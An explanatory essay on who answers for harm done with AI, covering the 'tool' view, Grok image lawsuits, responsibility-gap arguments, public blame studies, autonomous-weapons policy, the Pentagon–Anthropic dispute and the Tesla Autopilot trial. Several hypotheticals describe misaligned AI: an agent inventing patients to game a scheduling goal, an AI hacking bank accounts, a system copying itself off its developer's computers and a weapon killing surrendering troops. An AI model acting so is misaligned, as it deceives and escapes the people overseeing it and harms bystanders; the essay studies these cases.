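# Human responsibility for harm done with AI: the view of AI as a tool, and its limits

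## The claim that AI is a tool and people answer for what it does

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write text and software, make pictures, steer cars and carry out long tasks with little supervision. When such a system contributes to harm, people disagree about whether the person who gave the instruction, the company that built the system, or perhaps nobody should answer for it. A common answer, the tool view, is that an AI system is an instrument, so humans are responsible for its effects.

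In everyday argument, people compare AI to a hammer, a knife or a gun. A hammer can drive a nail or break a window, and nobody sues its maker over the window. In January 2026, after users of the social network X got the chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including minors, one user wrote that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen for what somebody writes with it, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*. Philosophers call the general idea the value-neutrality thesis, which is that only the uses of a technology can be good or bad, not the technology itself. Joseph Pitt defended it in 2014 in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", but most philosophers of technology reject it.

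A bombing in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025 gave the argument a concrete case. Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck, which exploded outside the Trump International Hotel. Police said he had used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to look into how much explosive he needed, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone anonymously, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. The local sheriff called this use of AI a "game changer". OpenAI said ChatGPT had returned information already public on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity.

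The tool view fits these facts well. A man made the plan, and a search engine might have helped him about as much. But Lazzaro (2025), in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, thought that ease of use mattered more than OpenAI's reply allowed. That same week, people were using Runway, an AI video generator, to put cartoon Minions into real footage of mass shootings. A skilled editor could make such a clip with older software, but Runway users only had to type a sentence. Effort keeps some people from doing harm, so a tool that removes it can increase the number of harms even if a person still chooses every target. AI is also less predictable than a tool such as a hammer. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Lazzaro that nobody can predict what these systems will produce and that the techniques for keeping them safe are "limited and brittle".

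Lazzaro observed that Americans have long had the same debate about guns, and the comparison does not favour either side. The shooter is to blame, but US law also requires licensed dealers to check a buyer's background. In 2005, however, Congress shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products. Everyone involved agreed that a gun is a tool, but this did not settle whether dealers should have to check buyers or whether makers should be liable.

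### Three claims under one slogan

People who call AI "just a tool" may be making any of three claims, and they often slide from one to the next:

- A human always causes the harm.
- A human is always to blame for the harm.
- Rules should therefore bind the users of AI and not its developers.

Suppose a woman turns on the light in her cellar, and the spark ignites odourless gas that seeped in from the ground overnight. The explosion injures her neighbour. She caused the injury, but nobody is to blame for it, because nobody had reason to expect it. (The example adapts one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*.) If she instead knew about the gas and flipped the switch to hurt him, she would be entirely to blame. Neither judgement about blame settles whether builders should have to fit gas detectors, and a sensible town might well require them.

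Moving from blame to rules therefore requires a further premise, that rules should apply to whoever deserves the blame. Some philosophers have connected the two, but in a way that doesn't support the slogan. Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking where punishment or reward would be effective. By that standard, a developer who would respond to a fine by building better safeguards is responsible for that reason. R. Jay Wallace objected to such theories that blame looks backward, at a particular person who did wrong, and critics add that these theories can recommend blaming people known to be innocent when the results are good. The objection seems right about blame, and it is also a reason to separate the question of who deserves blame from the question of whom a rule should apply to.

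### The people along the chain

Several people usually stand between an AI system and the person it harms. For example, a dental practice might run its appointment book with an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, without anyone approving each step. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model or built the system around it (these may be two companies). The practice is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work. The user is the receptionist, who types that the dentist is ill and Thursday afternoon must be cleared. The agent then moves nine patients' appointments. The victim is one of those patients, a man with a spreading infection who never used the system and whose new appointment is two weeks later.

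The human director is whoever sets the system's goal in a given case. Here that is the receptionist. If the agent had moved the patients under a standing instruction from the practice to keep the diary full, it would be the practice, and in a test on the developer's own premises it would be the developer. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents calls on organisations to allocate responsibilities among developers, deployers, operators and end users. Deciding how much responsibility each should bear is harder.

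### Causing, blame, liability and duty

In the dental case, one can ask who caused the delay, who deserves blame for it, whom a court could make pay, and who had a duty to prevent it. The word "responsible" covers all four, and the answers can differ. The receptionist helped to cause the delay with a reasonable request and probably deserves no blame. Causing harm is never enough for blame, since a young child can cause harm without being to blame for it. Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes, so the practice might be legally liable even if no manager did anything wrong. The developer may now have a duty to make its agents ask before they move an urgent case, whatever anyone concludes about this delay.

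Philosophers have long disputed what blame requires, but most accounts share three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) sets out. The person must have had some control over the outcome, been able to know what might follow, and been free to act differently.

Harry Frankfurt challenged the last condition in 1969. In his example, Jones does something of his own accord. Black is ready to interfere with Jones's thinking and make him do it if he wavers, but never has to. Frankfurt argued that Jones is responsible even though he had no alternative. Critics doubt that the example removes every alternative, but it does make one excuse look weak. Someone who wanted the harm cannot escape blame by showing that it would have happened anyway. The lack of an alternative does excuse people who did not want the harm, such as a supervisor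 with no time or means to stop a machine.

Long before modern AI, computers made it hard to tell who had control and knowledge. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses over two years and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. This problem arises even if the Therac-25 is regarded as only a tool. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines further from human control create a responsibility gap, in which blame seems due for a harm although no human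 had enough control or knowledge to deserve it.

In law, the knowledge condition often takes the form of foreseeability, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected this kind of harm. The defendant's actual thoughts do not decide the matter, so failing to look ahead is no defence, and neither is failing to foresee the exact course of events. What counts as foreseeable also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the case of a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control when it spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were new at the time, so it was at least debatable whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept that excuse today.

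Conitzer's remark about unpredictable outputs may similarly excuse AI developers for any single output, but the excuse is limited. A company that knows its safeguards are brittle can foresee that some users will get past them, even if it cannot predict which users will or what the system will then produce.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

How well the tool view fits depends on what went wrong. If a resentful employee of the dental practice tells the agent to cancel the appointments of patients in pain, that is misuse, which is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. If the agent postpones an urgent patient because the referral arrived without its "urgent" label, that is an accident, because nobody meant any harm and the agent didn't know the case was urgent. If the practice tells the agent to keep the diary full, and the agent fills it with invented patients so that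 real ones cannot get a slot, that is misalignment, which is behaviour of an AI system that departs from what the people in charge of it intended.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described the usual division in older discussions into misuse and accident, with all unintended behaviour counted as accident. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the field by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend (they use "knowingly" in a very broad sense). A mistake is a harm that the system did not know it would cause. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They add that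 real cases often mix these categories. A misaligned system could, for instance, recruit a criminal to help it copy itself off the developer's computers.

Misuse fits the tool view best, because a person intends the harm. People answer for accidents with AI much as they do for accidents with brakes or boilers, though someone first has to work out who is responsible. Misalignment is harder to fit to this view. Nobody told the dental agent to invent patients, but people trained it and put it to work, so humans still caused the harm in a weak sense. Blaming them has to rest on what they should have foreseen, since none of them wanted what happened.

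Even an apparent accident can result from deliberate choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complain that discussion of misuse and accidents tends to focus on the last step in the causal chain. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. So humans were responsible, as the tool view implies, and several of them worked for the company developing the car.

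### What supporters want from the view, and what critics fear

Supporters of the tool view want to deny companies an excuse for harm and to make machines seem less mysterious. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) disputes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that AI is an agent and not just a tool. (The Christian Post reported that at Davos in January 2026, Harari called AI a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.) Margaryan argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention and must reflect on and regulate its own conduct, which current machines cannot do. Margaryan warns that describing machines as agents takes agency away from individuals and gives it to the people who design and control the machines.

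Part of the disagreement between Harari and Margaryan is over the meaning of "autonomous". Computer scientists call a system autonomous if it can do complex tasks for long periods without a human in the loop, while moral philosophers call a person autonomous if they act on their own thoughts and motives. Harari can be right in the first sense and Margaryan in the second. A system that chooses its own steps may still not be something people can sensibly blame, but that does not give anyone control over those steps.

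Per Axbom criticises the hammer comparison in *If a hammer was like AI* (2023), but accepts that AI is a tool and objects only to calling it "just" a tool. A soap dispenser that does not respond to dark skin is also a tool, and its manufacturer is at fault. Axbom is wary of companies that speak of a machine with "a mind of its own", since a washing-machine maker could not excuse shrunken clothes that way. Margaryan agrees with Axbom on this point.

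Other critics worry about the opposite excuse, that everything depends on the user. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) point to the small notice that tells people to check ChatGPT's answers, which leaves the checking to users even though the product's confident tone invites trust. They accept that users bear some responsibility, and that courts rightly penalised lawyers who cited false information from AI. But drawing on studies of the climate debate, they argue that talk about individual conduct diverts public attention from rules for companies. Holding users responsible is still compatible with holding companies responsible.

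Still, companies use the tool view as a defence. Russell Bloodworth, an Arkansas photographer, has pleaded not guilty to more than 200 charges after police accused him of using Grok to turn photographs of children into sexual images. Families sued xAI, Grok's developer, and xAI sued Bloodworth. In its complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral" tool whose every image results from the user's prompts, and asks the court to make Bloodworth pay its costs of defending the families' lawsuits, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026). A lawyer for one family replies that xAI promoted Grok's "spicy" images and set too few limits. If Bloodworth did everything xAI alleges, he would be to blame, but xAI would still need to answer the criticism of Grok's design.

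Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has brought a similar dispute to the High Court in London over sexualised images of her. The company, now called SpaceXSI, denies liability, arguing in part that it did not determine what users typed. Asato counters that the company rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controls, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). If she is right, the pen comparison fails for Grok, because a pen does not add to what its user writes.

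The company also keeps control over its product while people use it, whereas a toolmaker gives up control when the tool is sold. CNA's *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) reports that the company said, in a July 2026 lawsuit against another user, that it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year and sent 73,604 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Those numbers are evidence of effort but also of control, which is one of the conditions of blame.

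These disputes leave three questions open. Who is responsible for harm done by an AI system when the developer, deployer and user each had partial control and knowledge? Can developers prevent malicious use by training the model to refuse or by filtering requests, or does the protection have to come from elsewhere? Could an advanced system become impossible to stop, even for the people responsible for it under the tool view?

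## Autonomous weapons and the argument that no one may be responsible

The responsibility gap matters most where a machine can kill. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an uncrewed aircraft flown by a sophisticated AI system that picks its own targets. The aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Sparrow rules out the ordinary excuses by stipulating that the system did not misidentify the soldiers or receive garbled orders, and that it attacked with full knowledge. In his scenario it also had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

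Sparrow asks who should face the charge here because he thinks an army can fight justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths it causes. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. In practice, courts also cannot prosecute war crimes without culprits. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is at fault, but he objects to a kind of weapon that would typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

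### The programmer, the commander and the machine

The programmers would deserve blame if they had been negligent, but Sparrow gives two reasons why they need not have been. The manufacturer may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes over responsibility. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

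Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will land off target, and is held responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks this is fair for weapons that are merely unreliable, which is how he classes the weapons of 2007. He thinks it becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the choice without determining it.

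The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that to hold someone responsible is to treat them as a proper object of punishment, and that punishment has to make its object suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy, and if they would feel they had wronged it should it turn out to be innocent. But a robot like that would be a moral person. Its death would matter as much as a soldier's, so there would be no point in sending it to war to spare soldiers.

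Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own choices in battle, so the adults who send them do not fully control them. But the children are too young to understand the moral side of what they do. An army could declare the commanding officer responsible for an autonomous weapon, but it would sometimes punish the officer for something he or she could not control. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer, and therefore unethical.

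Much of this depends on what it means for the weapon to choose. Sparrow admits that the sense in which it "could" attack the wrong target is somewhat mysterious. If he means only that the weapon sometimes does what nobody expected, the artillery comparison still holds and the officer is responsible. If he means that the choice is the weapon's own, as an adult's choice is, it is hard to see why the weapon is not responsible itself. His argument requires a weapon autonomous enough to excuse the humans but not autonomous enough to be blamed. He offers child soldiers as evidence that this middle ground exists. But many people would blame an officer who arms a child for what the child does, and Sparrow's argument requires that the officer not be to blame.

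Sparrow agreed that requiring a person to approve every strike would avoid the problem for a while. He did not expect the rule to last, because air combat was becoming too fast for human reactions, enemies could jam the radio link, and a country that required approval would lose to one that did not. Even under such a rule, a pilot might fire at an icon on a screen because software had marked it as hostile.

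### Matthias on learning machines

Three years before Sparrow, Andreas Matthias reached a similar conclusion in *The responsibility gap* (2004), using lifts and robot pets as examples. He started from the usual rule that an operator who follows the manual is responsible for what a machine does, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification. By telling the operator what the machine will do, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator.

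A machine that learns while it runs does not fit this rule. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. He also imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that finds out by experiment that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. His argument can be set out in steps:

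1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Learning machines change their behaviour during use, and nobody can directly read what a neural network has learned. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what the machine will do in a particular case.
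3. Better engineering cannot remove all the errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.
4. Human supervision often cannot make up for this, because the machine is too fast, has better information than the supervisor, or works where no expert is available.
5. There is therefore a growing class of machine actions for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

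Sparrow wanted armies to refuse such machines, but Matthias thought society could not do without them in fields such as traffic control and medical diagnosis. He wanted moral practice and the law to address the gap instead. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

The second step applies fully only to machines that keep learning while in use. If a system's parameters stay fixed after training, its maker can at least test the same system that customers will use, though nobody can tell everything it has learned by inspecting its parameters.

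The argument's weakest step is from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody is responsible for it". Matthias considers the reply that manufacturers know how often their machines fail, but dismisses it in a footnote. He argues that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this does not guarantee against errors, so it does not help to decide who is responsible. Yet people rely on this sort of knowledge whenever they judge a risk. A drunk driver cannot predict which journey will end in a crash, and nobody accepts that as an excuse. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate issue, though several of his critics consider it the main one.

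### Owners and their tools

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) argues that people remain responsible for what autonomous machines do, because they own robots and determine their behaviour, either directly or by deciding how the robots will learn. (By "slaves" she means servants that people own.) She therefore holds that damage done by a robot, like damage done by any other tool, is the fault of its operator, or of the manufacturer if the robot was badly made. She sees no more technical reason to expect moral agency from an autonomous gun than from a cash machine or a dishwasher.

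Bryson worries that institutions would blame machines for harm that people caused. After US soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, some people called the privates "bad apples", although she thinks the ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command that created the conditions there. A robot would be even more convenient to blame. In a Princeton CITP blog post, *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, she adds that talk of "killer robots" protects the people and organisations who are the real moral actors. She also argues, in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, that people are obliged not to make AI to which they would have moral obligations. If everyone met that obligation, no robot would ever become the moral person that Sparrow describes.

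Bryson and Sparrow agree that present machines cannot be to blame. Bryson infers that people must be, while Sparrow thinks that perhaps nobody is. Ownership is a good reason to make someone answer for the damage and pay for it, but it does not show that the owner did anything wrong. The officer may have followed the manual exactly, and the factory may have built the aircraft exactly to its design. Bryson could reply that any weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers has a defective design. That is plausible, but whether the designers deserve blame would still depend on what they could have known, and her argument does not settle the case in which they could not have known.

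### Blame for the decision to deploy

Someone can accept Matthias's first four steps and still reject his conclusion, by blaming the commander for deciding to use a weapon known to be unpredictable. The commander had full control over whether the aircraft took off, although the commander could not control the bombing after that.

Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, go further and reject the first step. In their view, people can be responsible for an outcome they could not control if they helped to cause it, made a considered decision, and knew or should have known what might follow. Their example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but knew about the risk and chose to drive. They argue that a commander likewise may not know when or where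 an autonomous weapon will go wrong, but the kinds of accident are limited and killing civilians is obviously one of them. They also draw the opposite conclusion from the example of child soldiers, and hold the officer responsible.

They apply the same reasoning to the occupant of a self-driving car, but it is less convincing there, because an ordinary occupant knows far less than the manufacturer about how the car can fail.

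But knowing about a risk can't be enough to make someone blameworthy. Every driver knows that cars sometimes kill cyclists, and people don't blame a careful driver for an unavoidable crash. They blame the driver with epilepsy because the risk was unreasonable. So this reply needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. Suppose thorough tests had shown an autonomous aircraft to be less likely than human pilots to attack surrendering troops. A commander who chose it might have made the most humane choice available, and it would be odd to call them a war criminal after one terrible failure. If nobody had tested the aircraft, or the tests had gone badly, the commander and the officials who approved it would be reckless. Recklessness is still a lesser wrong than deliberately killing prisoners, and Sparrow could object that the victims' families are owed someone who answers for the killing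 itself.

Blaming people for the decision to deploy seems sufficient for the weapons that Sparrow himself compares to artillery, but it works less well for a very reliable weapon that fails in a way no one had reason to expect. Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm, but they doubt that this would always be a problem. If the purpose of blame is prevention, an engineer might repair the system without anyone being punished. If its purpose is to affirm the worth of the victim, a funeral can do that too. The argument about repair works well for lifts, but the argument about funerals is less convincing for Sparrow's soldiers, since a funeral would not tell their families why an army killed them after they had surrendered.

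### Taking responsibility without blame

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that nobody may be to blame, and rejects only the assumption that responsibility ends there. If a small child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, the parents have done nothing wrong, but people still expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger might, would seem to misunderstand what being a parent involves. Goetze calls the parents' relation to the child's act moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear how far a person's own agency is involved in what someone or something else does.

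Goetze argues that developers are entangled with their systems in this way. They choose the training data, write the reward function that defines success for the system, and judge when the training is finished. If an autonomous drone kills a child, its developers therefore owe something to the family even if the death is not their fault. They might apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation and change the system. Perhaps they should also give up military work. The officers and politicians who authorised the drone have similar duties.

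Goetze prefers this to strict liability, a legal rule that makes people pay for certain harms even if they were not at fault. Such a rule may be good policy, but it does not settle how to judge the people who pay, or whether they owe an apology.

This gives Sparrow part of what he asked for, since the relatives would at least get an explanation from someone with a duty to give it, but it does not identify anyone to put on trial. Goetze also says that the duty is stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity. Oddly, an engineer who works on drones only for the salary would then seem to owe the family less than a devoted colleague does. Goetze does not say how hundreds of engineers, officers and officials should divide these duties among themselves.

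### Whom people blame when asked

All these philosophers deny that present machines can deserve blame, but many other people are willing to blame them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants. Each participant read a version of a story in which money disappears from a hacked bank account. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

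In the first study, 50 participants considered a story in which a user asked an AI system to make money and the system did so by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. The second study had 159 participants, divided among three versions of the story, one of misuse and two of misalignment.

| Version of the story | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
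|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

The ratings of causation followed the same pattern. When the user ordered the crime, participants saw the user as the main cause, although the AI carried it out. In earlier research with humans in both roles, people had generally seen the one who carried out the act as more of a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as having little autonomy. More surprisingly, participants gave the user about half the maximum blame even when the AI had chosen both the goal and the method.

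The third study, with 160 people, swapped the roles so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants blamed the human more in both versions. When the AI had asked only for money and the human chose to hack, participants rated the human's blame at 94 and the AI's at about 25.

Another 160 people read versions of the story that included a developer. In the misuse version, the developer had discovered in testing that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated the developer and the malicious user as causes to about the same degree, but blamed the user more. They thought the developer was best placed to foresee the harm. In the misalignment version, where the developer had skipped the security tests, participants rated the developer and the AI as causes to a similar degree. Adding a developer lowered the ratings for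 the user but hardly changed those for the AI.

The last study, again with 160 people, split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, average blame for the user fell from 50 in the second study to 28, although the user's conduct was the same. A company or a lawyer could therefore shift blame by describing the system in more detail.

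These comparisons are between groups recruited separately for each study. All five studies used one story about bank accounts, so the results may not carry over to weapons. The story also spelled out what each party had done, which real investigators have to find out. Above all, the ratings show what people think, which doesn't settle who is to blame. Sparrow argued that blaming somebody for a robot's war crime would be unjust, and he never denied that people would do it. The ratings matter more for the law, because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, and these participants readily found human causes even when the AI had acted on its own.

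### Human judgment in US weapons policy

Governments have to assign responsibility for weapons even though philosophers still disagree about it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons systems, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

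In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to keep humans responsible for autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill, which would bind the Pentagon only if it became law. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected its targets. Commanders and operators would keep "ultimate human responsibility" for force, and no AI system could decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft does not require a person to approve each conventional strike, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

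Some of these provisions bear on the arguments about blame. Targeting records would help explain to relatives why someone died, an explanation Sparrow thinks they are owed. The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses, which would make it harder for a commander who could have consulted it to call the next failure unforeseeable. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check whether weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. But as the Arms Control Association notes, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, and without good tests nobody can judge whether a decision to deploy a weapon was reckless.

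Official doctrine now reflects the pressure of speed that Sparrow predicted. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets without announcing the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the new text describes future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not necessarily contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing present practice rather than a possible future.

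### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon has also argued with a supplier over who may set limits on a model's use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

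The Pentagon did not accept the two exceptions. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the Pentagon barred contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation. The statute behind that designation requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that it did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. The judge also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

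On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The second statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that the supplier's motive does not matter. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had passed the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, welcomed the ruling because it would keep private companies' opinions out of the chain of command.

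Michael's position, that officers should decide how to use the tool because they answer for the use of force, is close to the tool view. There is a good case for this in a democracy, where elected officials, not companies, direct the armed forces. But a supplier may still have some responsibility of its own. If Anthropic believed that Claude was too unreliable to choose human targets, it could foresee the deaths that might result, even if the order was lawful. The majority itself treats Anthropic as able to shape, through training, what Claude does when the government uses it, so Anthropic, like xAI with Grok, keeps some control over its product.

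The judges decided whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic. They did not decide who would be to blame if an AI system bombed surrendering soldiers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was then still pending, and the Pentagon could continue to exclude Claude.

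## Tesla's Autopilot trial: dividing the blame between driver and manufacturer

Courts have gone further in dividing responsibility for cars than for weapons. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a crash in which the driver had switched on Tesla's Autopilot and was not looking at the road. It assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one third to Tesla.

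Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps the car at a distance from the one ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps it in its lane. Engineers class it as a Level 2 system, which means the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought his Model S in early 2019, partly for his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo in Florida. On 25 April he was a few miles from home, on a mostly unlit, two-lane rural road. Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts both sides accepted in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot kept to 45 miles per hour on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. The car kept steering itself, and the dashboard showed a message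 that the cruise control would not brake. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had stopped to look at the stars. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo suffered broken bones and a brain injury.

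McGee told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He also agreed that he had known that noticing stop signs was his job, not the car's. But he had expected the car to avoid hitting a parked vehicle. "I trusted the technology too much," he testified, according to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025). In courtroom notes published in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025), he said he had become "too comfortable" as one drive after another went well.

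### The case against Tesla

The lawyer for Angulo and for Benavides Leon's estate agreed that McGee had been negligent, but argued that Tesla had made his negligence easier and more dangerous. He and his colleagues faulted the car for lacking three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

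Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had urged six carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to better detect whether drivers were attentive, but Tesla did not respond.

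Tesla also had records of how McGee used Autopilot. The system warned drivers when it detected inattention, and a driver who ignored too many warnings got a "strikeout" and lost the feature for the rest of the trip. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often restored Autopilot by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Despite these records, Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

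The evidence about marketing was weaker. Tesla had said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had repeatedly spoken as if self-driving cars were nearly finished. But nobody showed that McGee had seen the video or heard those statements, and he did not think Musk's claims had affected his purchase. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings had no data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. That number is worrying, but McGee said he had understood that his car could not drive itself.

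### Tesla's defence

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) called McGee "reckless in the extreme" and blamed him alone. It argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. At trial, its lawyer Joel Smith argued that the dropped phone must have caused the crash, because McGee had driven through the same junction 30 or 40 times without crashing. Tesla had already won two trials in California by blaming driver error, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025).

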